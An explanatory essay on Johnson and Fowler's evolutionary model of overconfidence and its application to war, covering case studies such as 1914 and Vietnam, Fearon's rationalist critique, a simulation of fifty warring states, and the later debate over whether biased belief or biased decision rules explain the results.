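# Can overconfidence pay? Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence in war, and AI races

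## Overconfidence as a cause of war: Johnson's 2004 argument

Overconfidence is the belief that one is stronger, more able or more likely to succeed than one really is. Psychologists find it in sport, business and finance, among other fields, and many historians and political scientists blame it for wars. Dominic Johnson, a scholar of international relations at Oxford who also trained as an evolutionary biologist, developed a theory of how it leads to war in *Overconfidence and War* (2004). In 2011, he and the political scientist James Fowler argued that overconfidence can still beat accurate self-assessment in competition, which would help explain why such a harmful error is so common.

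### The war puzzle

Johnson starts from what political scientists call the war puzzle, which is why two sides fight instead of settling. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example in which two states must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B (as fractions of the prize), then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war widens the range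 of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and $100 cannot be split to give both sides that much. More generally, if A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, no deal is possible when p + r exceeds 1 + c_A + c_B, which is 1.4 in this example. Two states that each see a 65% chance of winning can therefore still settle, but they cannot if each sees a 75% chance. Mutual optimism, where both sides expect to do well from fighting, can thus block a bargain, but only when it outweighs the cost of the war.

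### Positive illusions

Rational states with the same information should not disagree that badly. Johnson replies that states are no more rational than the people who lead them, and that people are prone to positive illusions, which lead them to overestimate themselves, their control over events, and their safety from risk. A leader with all three illusions will overrate the army, expect to control the war once it starts, and underestimate what might go wrong.

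Johnson thinks that natural selection may have favoured these illusions because they once helped in combat. A fighter convinced of victory fights harder and bluffs better. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), in *Dead Certain*, add that a confident man may have enlarged his coalition by winning over waverers. They suggest that this advantage has gone because the old signals and feedback no longer work with mass armies, modern weapons and leaders far from the battlefield. A president's confidence does not intimidate enemy soldiers, and the president does not learn within minutes if it was misplaced.

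This evolutionary story and the claim about war could each be true without the other. Positive illusions might cause wars whatever their origin, and evidence about 1914 could not establish what was advantageous in ancestral raids.

To test his claim about war, Johnson needed signs of illusion that a historian could look for. *US fights not for freedom*, Palaima's (2005) review of the book, lists four: leaders overestimate their own side, they underestimate the enemy, they neglect intelligence, and the two sides' estimated chances of victory add up to more than 100%. How much illusions influence a decision depends mainly on the type of government and how seriously people debate the matter, and the chief restraints are constitutional checks and open argument.

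### Two wars and two crises

Johnson compares two crises that became wars with two that did not. In the summer of 1914, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in the great powers of Europe, and in the 1960s the United States escalated its war in Vietnam. But at Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia without a fight, and in October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In *Who dares wins* (2004), his doctoral thesis on the same four cases, Johnson concludes that positive illusions substantially influenced the decisions to go to war, and that something restrained them in the two crises that ended peacefully.

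Johnson's evidence for 1914 includes war plans. In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, he writes that Russia had perhaps the least reason of any great power to expect victory, yet settled on attacking Germany and Austria at the same time. On Vietnam, Palaima retells the book's account of how Walt Rostow, a State Department official and later President Lyndon Johnson's security adviser, suppressed a Policy Planning Council report which argued strongly that bombing would not work. The report never reached the president. This looks like neglect of intelligence, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation, ignorance of critical information. Dominic Johnson considered this alternative, along with groupthink, domestic politics and rational choice. In Palaima's summary, he reached the modest conclusion that these explanations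 still leave room for positive illusions.

Cuba and Vietnam are the most instructive pair, because the United States avoided war over Cuba in 1962 but escalated in Vietnam in 1965. Its type of government was the same in both cases, so that cannot explain the difference. Better debate might explain it, and so might nuclear weapons, which made war in 1962 far more destructive than war in Vietnam looked in 1965. By Fearon's reasoning, the more the two sides would lose by fighting, the easier it is to find a deal, even if their illusions stay the same.

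Four cases are too few to tell which it was. Johnson was right to include peaceful crises, since a study of wars alone would have nothing to compare them with. He quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's finding that some false optimism preceded every major war since 1740. This does not show that optimism makes war more likely, because we would also need to know how often false optimism preceded crises that ended peacefully.

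Hindsight is a worse problem. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the standard example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The estimate may have been bad, or the general may have been unlucky, and we cannot tell which from a single battle. A historian who knows that a war went badly will find the leaders' hopes foolish, but will judge the same hopes more kindly if the crisis passed without war.

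The book counts Munich as a case in which realism kept the peace, but that peace lasted eleven months, and Palaima says only that the leaders averted war "at least temporarily". The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed that an agreement would satisfy Hitler, which one could even code as an illusion of control. If the same conduct can be coded as either realism or illusion, the signs used to tell them apart are too loosely defined to provide much evidence.

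### Confidence in the laboratory

Johnson and his co-authors concede in *Dead Certain* that case studies cannot show whether overconfidence causes war or how much it matters compared with other factors. An experiment can provide better evidence, and Johnson and colleagues published one in 2006. Participants played political leaders in a networked wargame and had to resolve a dispute with an opponent.

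The men overrated their chances of success; the women did not. Players who were more overconfident were also more likely to attack.

Johnson and colleagues later described the result as a significant step in validating a link between overconfidence and aggression. But the association does not by itself show that confidence caused the attacks. Men rated their chances higher, and if they were also readier to attack for some other reason, confidence would be correlated with attacks even if it caused none of them.

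The setting also limits the result. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that players in a competitive game may simply have been trying to win instead of choosing the policy they thought most appropriate.

The 2012 follow-up used scenarios closer to real politics. Johnson and colleagues asked 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to respond as US president to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. In each case, the men chose between some form of concession, negotiation and attack. Those who were more confident that their policy would succeed chose more aggressive policies. The study measured confidence but not overconfidence, since nobody can know whether a policy would have worked in an invented crisis. And because the men rated the policy they had chosen, choosing it may have made them more confident in it.

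### Officials and recent wars

Friedman studied people closer to those who advise on war than laboratory volunteers are. The participants were 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements about statements on world affairs. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. About 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering "50%" to everything.

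Friedman, however, measures something different from Johnson. An official who is wrongly 90% sure of defeat is overconfident by Friedman's test but underconfident by Johnson's. A second experiment comes a little closer to Johnson's measure. In one pair of questions, half of the officials judged the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and half judged the chance of the opposite. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% rather than 100%, so officials lean towards believing whatever statement they are given. Friedman connects this with mutual optimism, which requires at least one state to overrate its chance of a good outcome. Officials asked whether an invasion will succeed may therefore overestimate its chance of success.

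These were quick survey answers, and more careful judgments may differ. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. Reading for two minutes about earlier officials' errors improved the average score significantly, which would be surprising if overconfidence were a fixed trait inherited from ancestral combat.

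Friedman's surveys do not test overconfidence in any particular war. Monica Duffy Toft (2026), a scholar of international security at Tufts University, argues that overconfidence affected the American war in Iran. In her view, the quick success of the US intervention in Venezuela in January 2026 led to overconfidence, and the administration then failed to foresee that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones. Her account is plausible, but she wrote it during the war, when the early setbacks were already known, so it has the same hindsight problem as the 2004 cases. Toft also reports that the US, which has had no embassy in Tehran since 1979, relied on thin intelligence and did not know how far Iran had rebuilt its forces. With that information, even a government that was not overconfident could have misjudged the war.

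### Could rational states have fought the same wars?

Fearon accepts that biased leaders may start wars, but he asks whether wars can also start without them and finds two ways they can.

One way is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. Each state knows more than its rival about its own forces and resolve. Both would gain from sharing that knowledge, but each also gains by exaggerating its strength to win concessions, or by hiding its plans to keep the advantage of surprise. So neither can believe what the other tells it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning, because a Russia that meant to back down would have said the same. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". They may have been reasonably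 refusing to take a rival at its word, rather than underestimating the enemy as Johnson's account suggests.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how hard it is to separate the two readings. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Johnson lists the war as a striking case of Russian overconfidence, given Japan's superior navy and larger army. Fearon points out that Japan had much better intelligence and knew far better than Russia, or any European power except its ally Britain, how much a decade of reform had improved Japanese troops. Japan could not reveal this without being disbelieved or giving away its plan. Most European observers shared Russia's error, which is evidence against blaming it on a peculiarly Russian vanity. Where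 records allow, historians can check whether leaders had accurate reports and dismissed them, which would support Johnson, or never had such reports, which would support Fearon.

Fearon's other route to war, a commitment problem, requires no disagreement about strength. Suppose that state A's chance of winning a war against state B will rise from p₁ today to p₂ tomorrow. A would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise. B does better to attack now if δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. B therefore attacks when its coming decline is large compared with the cost of war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every great-power war between 1848 and 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor is right, the outbreak of war in 1914 can be explained without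 overconfidence.

Theorists also dispute whether mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, who made the idea famous, blamed irrational moods for it. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, prove that if war happens only when both sides prefer it to a settlement, mutual optimism cannot make rational states fight. A rational state treats its rival's willingness to fight as evidence of strength and becomes less optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the proof depends on two implausible assumptions, and that if either is dropped, enough optimism can cause war. One mechanism is a trade-off facing a state that is unsure of its rival. A larger demand gains it more if the rival gives in, but also raises the risk of war.

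Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, then let either side start a war alone. In their example, a country is equally likely to have a new offensive weapon, a defence against that weapon, or neither, and its rival does not know which. The weapon beats an undefended country 90% of the time and loses to a defended one 70% of the time; all other contests are even. Averaged over possible rivals, a country with the weapon and a country with the defence each expect to win 17 times in 30, so both count as optimistic if the losses from war are small enough. Yet only the country with the weapon attacks, because the defended country has an advantage only against a rival that will attack anyway. Against any other rival, it would suffer the losses of war for an even chance of winning. Two defended countries therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic,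 while a country with the weapon attacks a country with neither, which expects to lose.

When two rational states' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than one, that is therefore a poor indicator of war between them. But Fey and Ramsay also show that the possibility of a single optimistic side is enough to create some risk of war, and Johnson's argument requires only one overconfident leader. Their reasoning also shows where a bias would do harm, since a rational leader treats the enemy's readiness to fight as bad news about the chances of winning, and a leader under a positive illusion may not.

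### Washington's confidence

Johnson later took a more favourable view of overconfidence. *Strategic Instincts* (2020) presents it and two other biases as instincts that can give leaders an advantage, in moderation and in the right setting. His example for overconfidence is George Washington. Britain was the world's leading power and the favourite to win the American War of Independence, and the Americans lost most of the battles. Johnson argues that Washington's great confidence kept him fighting long enough to turn the war, above all with his raid across the Delaware on Christmas night 1776.

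Hindsight makes the bias look useful here. Washington won, but one could as easily say that he judged his chances correctly. Johnson also quotes the historian Joseph Ellis, who thinks the British commander could probably have ended the revolution that November with more aggressive tactics. If so, Washington's boldness succeeded partly because his opponent was cautious. Equally confident rebels who lost to a bolder general do not become examples. And "moderate amounts" of the bias will fit any outcome unless someone states the right amount in advance.

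Johnson judges the Munich crisis differently in his later book, *Strategic Instincts*. Max Beilby's review for the site Darwinian Business reports that Johnson now treats appeasement as a disaster and blames Chamberlain for lacking a useful bias, the tendency to attribute a rival's threatening behaviour to character instead of circumstance. This does not strictly contradict Johnson's earlier verdict, which concerned whether leaders avoided war in 1938, not whether Britain was wise to avoid it then. But if fighting earlier would have been better, a bias that makes war more likely is sometimes worth having. Deciding whether it is a fault then requires comparing the gains from boldness with the losses, a calculation that Johnson and Fowler's 2011 model makes explicit, instead of just counting the wars it causes.

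## How overconfidence can win: the 2011 model and a simulation of warring states

Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), published in its final form in *Nature* in 2011, models competition as a contest between two individuals over a prize. The contest can represent a fight between animals, a lawsuit or a territorial dispute between states.

### The contest

Each individual either claims the prize or leaves it. If neither claims it, neither gains anything. If only one does, it gets the prize, worth r, without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one takes the prize.

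Two individuals who could see exactly which of them was stronger would never fight, because the weaker one would concede and save the cost. Fights happen because each misjudges the other. Write θ_i for the strength of individual i and θ_j for the strength of its rival. Half the time i perceives the rival's strength as θ_j + ε, and half the time as θ_j − ε, where ε is the perception error. It also adds a confidence bias, k_i, to its own strength. The bias is positive for an overconfident individual, zero for an unbiased one and negative for an underconfident one. Individual i claims the prize if it thinks it is the stronger:

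θ_i + k_i > θ_j ± ε

Only the gap between the two strengths matters, so overrating oneself by k has the same effect as underrating every rival by k. The rival cannot perceive the bias, so looking confident never makes the other side back down. Johnson and Fowler deliberately left out bluffing to test whether overconfidence could be beneficial without it.

The rule for claiming does not depend on r or c. An individual that thinks it is slightly weaker than its rival leaves the prize, even if the prize is very valuable and fighting would do little harm. A bias can help because, under those conditions, it makes sense to challenge even a rival that looks somewhat stronger, and an overconfident individual does so without working this out.

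Let p_W be the chance that an individual fights and wins, p_L the chance that it fights and loses, and p_O the chance that it takes the prize unopposed. Its expected payoff is then:

p_W(r − c) − p_L c + p_O r

Individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, or others copy them, so their level of confidence spreads. According to Johnson and Fowler, overconfidence can raise the payoff in two ways. An overconfident individual sometimes claims a prize it would have lost in a fight, and gets it because a stronger but cautious rival concedes. It also keeps prizes it would have won in a fight but that a more modest individual would have given up after overestimating the rival. However, it also loses more fights.

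Whether overconfidence gains more than it loses depends on the benefit/cost ratio, r/c. In *Evolution of Narcissism*, Dell'Amore (2011) reports Johnson's example of an island whose oil is worth a hundred billion dollars and a war over it that costs ten billion. The ratio is 10, which favours boldness. If the war is expensive and the island nearly worthless, caution does better.

### A worked example

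In this example, ε = 0.5, r = 2 and c = 1, and the overconfident type has k = 0.5. The difference in strength between two randomly chosen individuals follows a standard normal distribution, so their strengths differ by less than 1 in about two encounters out of three. The average payoffs below are calculated from Johnson and Fowler's formula, but they do not report these payoffs themselves.

| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
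|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased individual** | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| **Overconfident individual** | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Suppose one overconfident newcomer enters an unbiased population. Half the time, it overrates its rival by 0.5. Its confidence bias cancels this mistake, so it claims the prize whenever it is stronger. An unbiased individual making the same mistake would walk away whenever its true advantage was less than 0.5. The other half of the time, the newcomer underrates its rival by 0.5. Its bias then doubles the mistake, so it challenges rivals up to 1 unit stronger.

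Over all encounters, the newcomer has a 55% chance of getting the prize, compared with 45% for an unbiased individual, which raises its average payoff by 0.19. Its chance of having to fight is 22% instead of 10%, which lowers it by 0.12. Together, these changes raise the average payoff from 0.81 to 0.88.

In this example, the newcomer was strong enough to win each of its additional prizes. Its additional challenges to stronger rivals gain it nothing, because an unbiased rival that is more than 0.5 stronger never misjudges the gap badly enough to concede. Stronger rivals would concede additional prizes only if they were underconfident, or if errors varied in size and were sometimes large.

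The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Here, each individual does better by being overconfident, whichever type it meets. It gets 0.88 instead of 0.81 against an unbiased opponent, and 0.66 instead of 0.59 against an overconfident one. Overconfidence therefore spreads until everyone has it, and everyone then gets 0.66 instead of the 0.81 they would get in an unbiased population. Among unbiased individuals, one encounter in ten ends in a fight, and in another one in ten nobody claims the prize. Among overconfident individuals, somebody always claims the prize, but a third of encounters end in fights.

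With ε still at 0.5, the dilemma arises only when r/c is between about 1.28 and 5.1. Overconfidence beats accuracy against both types of rival once r/c exceeds the lower figure. Above the higher one, an overconfident population is also better off as a whole than an unbiased one, because the prizes that unbiased individuals leave unclaimed are then worth more than the cost of the extra fights. Johnson's oil island, with its ratio of 10, would be such a case. But this result assumes that an unclaimed prize benefits nobody. If two cautious governments both held back from the island, the oil would still be there the following year, and they could then agree on how to divide it.

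### Which populations last

A bias is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can outperform it. Johnson and Fowler used algebra to look for stable populations and checked the results by simulation. In one type of simulation, 1,000 individuals met in random pairs in each generation. Those with low payoffs were more likely to die, copies of the survivors replaced them, and a few mutants appeared with new values of k.

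When r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everyone has k = ε. Greater confidence would only add fights that the individual loses, because an individual with k = ε already claims every prize it could win in a fight, and the stronger rivals in such a population never concede. The most dangerous challenger to this population is an underconfident individual with k = −ε. It fights rarely and wins every fight it enters, but it gives up many prizes. Fighting less makes up for the lost prizes only when r/c is 3/2 or less.

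When the ratio of the prize's value to the cost of a fight (r/c) is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident individuals (k = ε) and underconfident ones (k = −ε) can coexist. Overconfident individuals do well against underconfident rivals but badly against each other, so neither type displaces the other. The overconfident share of the population is (3r − c)/(r + 2c), or two-thirds when r = c. If the perception error ε is small, an unbiased population can also persist in this range, and the outcome then depends on the starting population. Once ε exceeds about 1.34, some biased type can always invade an unbiased population.

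Below 1/3, a population of underconfident individuals (k = −ε) is stable. If errors are moderate, a mixture of unbiased individuals and very underconfident ones (k = −2ε) is also stable.

These thresholds depend on the artificial assumption that all errors are the same size. Johnson and Fowler also tried normally distributed errors with standard deviation ε, so that small errors were common and large ones rare. Overconfidence then won whenever r/c was above about 0.7, so it can spread even when each side loses more from a fight than the prize is worth. Below 0.7 underconfidence won, and accuracy was stable only exactly at the threshold. The threshold stayed near 0.7 when three individuals competed instead of two. It fell to 0.6 when winners lost 80% as much from a fight as losers did, and to 0.45 when they lost 20% as much.

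With either kind of error, the best bias grows with uncertainty, because it takes a larger bias to offset a larger mistake about the rival. Greater uncertainty therefore favours more overconfidence when the prize is valuable and more timidity when fighting would bring heavy losses. Johnson and Fowler infer that, when the stakes are high enough, overconfidence should be especially common in international relations, with novel or complex technologies, and with untested leaders and enemies, situations they call "precisely the most dangerous of scenarios".

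That prediction needs an additional assumption that the model does not include, which is that people's bias rises and falls with their uncertainty. In the model, selection adjusts k over many generations to a fixed level of uncertainty. People who inherited one fixed bias suited to the average contest of the past would not become more overconfident when facing an unfamiliar enemy.

The model's explanation of why people are overconfident today also depends on how much contested resources were worth relative to the cost of fighting for them. If they had been worth less than about 0.7 of that cost, the model would explain a timid species equally well. Johnson and Fowler argue that ancestral prizes may have been valuable enough, but they do not estimate the ratio. The main reason to think the ratio was high is that overconfidence is common, so its prevalence cannot also be an independent test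 of the theory.

### Hawks and Doves

The Hawk–Dove game, an older model of animal conflict, is a special case of Johnson and Fowler's model. Biologists use the game to explain why animals with dangerous horns or teeth seldom kill each other. Hawks always fight for a resource, while Doves display but retreat if attacked. When an injury harms an animal more than the resource benefits it, Hawks do badly once they are common because they keep meeting other Hawks, and the population settles into a mixture of Hawks and Doves.

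In Johnson and Fowler's terms, a Hawk has infinite confidence and always claims the prize, while a Dove has infinite underconfidence and never does. An individual with k = ε can invade a population of Hawks, a population of Doves or a stable mixture of the two. In the worked example, this individual still claims every prize it is strong enough to win against a Hawk, but it fights in only 67% of encounters, whereas a Hawk fights in all of them. Its average payoff against Hawks is 0.33, compared with zero for a Hawk. A distorted estimate of a rival's strength is therefore much better than no estimate, which is also why the model favours limited rather than unlimited overconfidence.

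### A bias or a better rule?

In a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) point out that a contestant could arrive at the winning behaviour in two ways. It could overestimate its own strength and follow the model's simple rule of fighting only if it thinks it is stronger. Or it could judge its strength correctly, work out how likely the rival is to claim, and conclude that opponents that seem slightly stronger are worth challenging. An observer who saw only who fought whom could not tell which method a contestant had used. Johnson and Fowler suggest that natural selection may have favoured the simple rule because it is quicker and takes less thought. That is a reasonable conjecture, but the model does not test it because it includes no penalty for thinking. The same distinction between biased beliefs and biased choices is central to the criticism by Marshall,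 Trimmer and colleagues in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*.

Selection can also favour errors other than overconfidence. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* simulates animals that misjudge the value of food rather than their own strength. Selection favoured animals that overestimated its value, either always or when hungry, and never those that underestimated it. According to the paper, this may be simply because overestimation leads to more contests. If so, selection in such models favours a readiness to compete, and overconfidence is one of several ways to produce it.

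Bluffing also changes the results. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016), each player has one number for how much it overrates itself and another for how much it bluffs, or exaggerates its strength to others. Players compete with their neighbours on a network and copy the more successful. Without punishment, both traits rose to high levels. Li and colleagues then punished bluffers exposed in fights by lowering their overconfidence and bluffing, with some probability, to the lowest levels in the population. Overconfidence almost disappeared when punishment was certain and conflicts were frequent. Bluffing was harder to remove because a bluff brings an immediate benefit.

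The benefit/cost ratio, which is decisive in the 2011 model, had little effect on overconfidence in Li and colleagues' model. But the two results are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues allowed players to be accurate or overconfident but never underconfident. Their model therefore could not reproduce the switch to underconfidence that occurs in the 2011 model when the ratio is low.

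Van Veelen and Nowak describe another way overconfidence could spread, even if it lowers the average payoff. People who think they are good at roulette lose money on average, but they play a lot, so the biggest winners will be among them. If only the top performers survive or attract imitators, overconfidence will spread even though most overconfident people are worse off for it.

### Fifty states on a grid

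A simulation of war in *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) produced a similar result. It divided a grid of 30 × 30 provinces among 50 states and gave each state a confidence factor, α, by which the state multiplies its own resources when deciding whether to attack. A state with α = 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. The median state began unbiased, with α = 1. As in the two-player model, confidence does not make a state look stronger to its rivals, and the outcome of a war depends on true strength.

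In every round, each state collects resources from its provinces and estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour. It attacks the neighbour it thinks it is most likely to beat, if the estimated chance exceeds an attack threshold, normally 50%. A state at war with several neighbours must divide its resources among them. The winner of each war takes one province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent and inherit its confidence factor.

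Over 200 runs, overconfident states came to dominate, even though the additional wars they start are all against stronger opponents. Johnson and colleagues then varied the size and edges of the grid, the number of states, the decisiveness of war and the initial spread of confidence. The median confidence factor ended above 1 under every combination, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09 with an average of 1.61, but states with extremely high confidence did not prosper.

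Johnson and colleagues attribute part of this to what they call the lottery effect. Overconfident states enter more wars, which is like buying more tickets. Many overreach and perish, but a few win several wars in succession, and each conquest brings resources that make the next one easier. Cautious states tend to fight only when a stronger neighbour attacks them, and they lose their provinces one by one. Most runs ended with a single state controlling the grid, so the result describes the states that outlasted all the others. A government choosing how confident to be would instead want to know how long a typical overconfident state survives.

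Joint attacks also help overconfident states. Each state looks for the neighbour it is most likely to beat, so several often attack the same weak state in the same round, and the victim has to split its forces. The attackers don't plan this and can't foresee it, but states that attack more often benefit from it more often.

The outcome also depends on the attack threshold. Suppose states attack only when they think their chance of winning is above 75%. An unbiased state will then pass up a war it has a 65% chance of winning, while an overconfident state that misreads 65% as 80% will attack, and will usually win. Raising the threshold above 50% therefore increases the advantage of overconfidence. Lowering it below 50% favours underconfidence, because unbiased states would then start wars they were likely to lose. As in the two-player contest, the bias helps by correcting an attack rule that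 does not suit the circumstances, so a state with a better rule would not need it.

States in the simulation cannot form defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues concede could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence. They argue that joint attacks arise without planning, whereas a defensive alliance needs commitments and some way to stop members from leaving the fighting to others. That is a fair reason to expect fewer defensive alliances than joint attacks, but defensive alliances do occur. States combined against Germany in the Second World War, and NATO exists to deter attacks on its members. The simulation therefore leaves out one of the main dangers that an overconfident conqueror faces.

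In the main runs, fighting also used up no resources, and a state could lose only the province it was defending. When Johnson and colleagues made each side lose resources in proportion to the enemy's effort, the surviving states were less confident the larger these losses were, and overconfidence prevailed only when the losses were fairly small. This agrees with the role of r/c in the two-player model. Johnson and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence still benefits states, since norms against conquest, foreign intervention and determined insurgencies have made modern wars more damaging to those who fight them. They cite estimates that states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started from 1500 onwards, and most of those they started since 1945. Those figures are consistent with boldness becoming more harmful, although a state can also lose a war it had good reason to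 expect to win. In the 2006 wargame, the more confident players did no better than the others.

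## Whether a false belief is needed: the model's critics and the theory of self-deception

Boldness can win contests in Johnson and Fowler's model, but a contestant can be bold without a false belief. This was the main objection Marshall and colleagues raised in 2013. They argued that overconfidence may do well only because it corrects a decision rule that ignores the stakes.

### Inflated belief or lower threshold

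Write θ̂_j for how strong the rival looks to contestant i, mistakes included. An overconfident contestant claims the prize when θ_i + k > θ̂_j. Subtracting k from both sides gives:

θ_i > θ̂_j − k

The second line describes the accurate but bolder contestant that van Veelen and Nowak had in mind, which challenges any rival that appears stronger by less than k. It claims the same prizes as the overconfident contestant and gets into the same fights. Because natural selection acts on results, it cannot favour either contestant unless they differ in some other way.

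A fight can be worthwhile even at poor odds if the prize is large enough relative to the cost. Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, calculate the expected gain for a contestant whose rival is certain to fight. If the contestant wins with probability p, the prize is worth r and the cost of fighting is c, the expected gain is p(r − c) − (1 − p)c, which simplifies to pr − c. Fighting is therefore worthwhile whenever p is greater than c/r. When the prize is worth four times the cost of a fight, any chance above 25% is enough.

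If the true chance of winning is 35%, fighting gains on average 0.4 times the cost of a fight. A contestant who insists on better than even odds will miss this opportunity unless he overrates himself. A contestant who applies the 25% threshold will take it with an accurate estimate. But if he overrates himself and mistakes a 15% chance for 30%, he will enter a fight that loses him 0.4 times its cost on average.

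Marshall and colleagues distinguish cognitive biases, distortions in what someone believes, from outcome biases, departures from the best choice. An outcome bias is harmful by definition, but a cognitive bias can be harmless or even useful, depending on the decision rule that goes with it. Cognitive biases are also hard to detect, because others see only what the person does.

### Error management

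Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* with *The evolution of error*. Their defence rests on error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss had proposed in 2000. According to the theory, when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, it is better to make the less harmful mistake more often in order to avoid the other. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns the toast is a nuisance, but one that stays silent during a fire can be fatal, so manufacturers make alarms very sensitive. If a missed fire did 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of fire exceeded one in a thousand, even though most of its alarms might then be false.

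A smoke alarm has no beliefs, however, and its owner can want it to sound while knowing that toast is the likelier cause. The example therefore supports biased action, which Marshall and colleagues do not dispute. Johnson and colleagues recognise that biased action does not require a false belief. They point out that a pedestrian can look carefully before crossing an empty road without believing that a car is coming. They also report that the contestants in the 2011 model behave just like a fully informed rational actor who builds a particular "risk premium" into every decision.

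So they need a reason why evolution would distort the belief itself, and they offer four. A distorted belief might have used fewer of the body's resources than an accurate calculation, allowed faster responses, or been easier to evolve from existing mental machinery. Finally, evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be beneficial immediately. A population that did fairly well with a simple rule and a bias could have been stuck on what biologists call a local peak, because every path to a better system led through something worse.

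This reply establishes that a false belief could be a way to act well with little calculation. It also assumes that acting equally well on an accurate belief would take more, which is not true in Johnson and Fowler's model. The rule "challenge rivals that look up to k stronger" takes no more calculation than "add k to your own strength", because each needs one number, which selection can set in advance. The false belief is therefore no simpler or faster to use in this model. The other two reasons for preferring it depend on what ancestral minds were like and which mutations were available, and nobody knows either in enough detail. A false belief may also do harm outside fights. Someone who overrates his strength may train less or turn down an ally, whereas a willingness to fight at poor odds affects only fights.

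Johnson and colleagues also point to 17 works, beginning with Pascal's wager, that contain similar reasoning but mostly don't cite each other. Many of these works, however, concern behaviour rather than belief. For example, Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko deliberately make no assumptions about belief in their model of superstition, which is why it can apply to bacteria. Such agreement is good evidence that unequal costs produce biased behaviour, but it is little help in deciding whether the bias lies in belief.

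In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett distinguish false beliefs that are themselves useful from mistakes made by a useful system. The sensitivity of a well-designed alarm is useful, for example, but the false alarms it causes are not. They think true beliefs are usually the most useful, but they single out positive illusions as false beliefs that may themselves bring benefits, for instance by making people more ambitious and persistent. This benefit differs from the one in the 2011 model, where confidence does not improve a contestant's performance.

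### Later models

Ramírez and Marshall tested the objection by giving contestants the better rule. In their first model, a challenger always fights for a resource, and its owner fights back only if it estimates its chance of winning at above c/r. Some bias still helped, but in the opposite direction from Johnson and Fowler's result. Owners did best with underconfidence when the resource was worth more than twice the cost of a fight, with overconfidence when it was worth between one and two times the cost, and with no bias when it was worth exactly twice the cost.

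The formulas show why. The owner allows for error in its view of the challenger, but in this version of the model its decision depends on the true difference in strength. With r/c = 4 and a perception error of 1, an unbiased owner fights challengers up to 0.67 stronger than itself, and loses to every one that is stronger. A bias of −0.67 prevents those fights, but so would an unbiased rule of fighting only when the estimated chance of winning is above one half. A contestant that already made the best use of its information could not gain by distorting it. The model therefore confirms the objection, though in an unexpected way, because the bias corrects a flaw in a rule that was designed to be rational.

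Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, separate the two kinds of bias more clearly. They give the example of a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Someone who knows the odds should take the bet, even though they will nearly always lose a dollar. In their model, people receive imperfect evidence about which of two situations they face, and one kind of mistake can have worse consequences than the other. Unequal consequences strongly affected choices even when beliefs were accurate, and small differences were enough. A bias in interpreting the evidence moved beliefs steadily away from the truth only when the bias was strong.

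The accompanying experiment showed the same effect of costs. Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a bias towards seeing intention behind events, but this had no detectable effect on choices. That is weak evidence against evolved biases in general, because the trigger may have failed and overconfidence is a different bias.

### Optimism that leads to inaction

If error management explains overconfidence, people should be most optimistic when they have little to lose by trying and a lot to gain by succeeding. Haselton and Nettle (2006) make this prediction in *The Paranoid Optimist*, but the philosopher Anneli Jefferson (2017) argues in *Born to be Biased?* that the data on optimism do not fit it.

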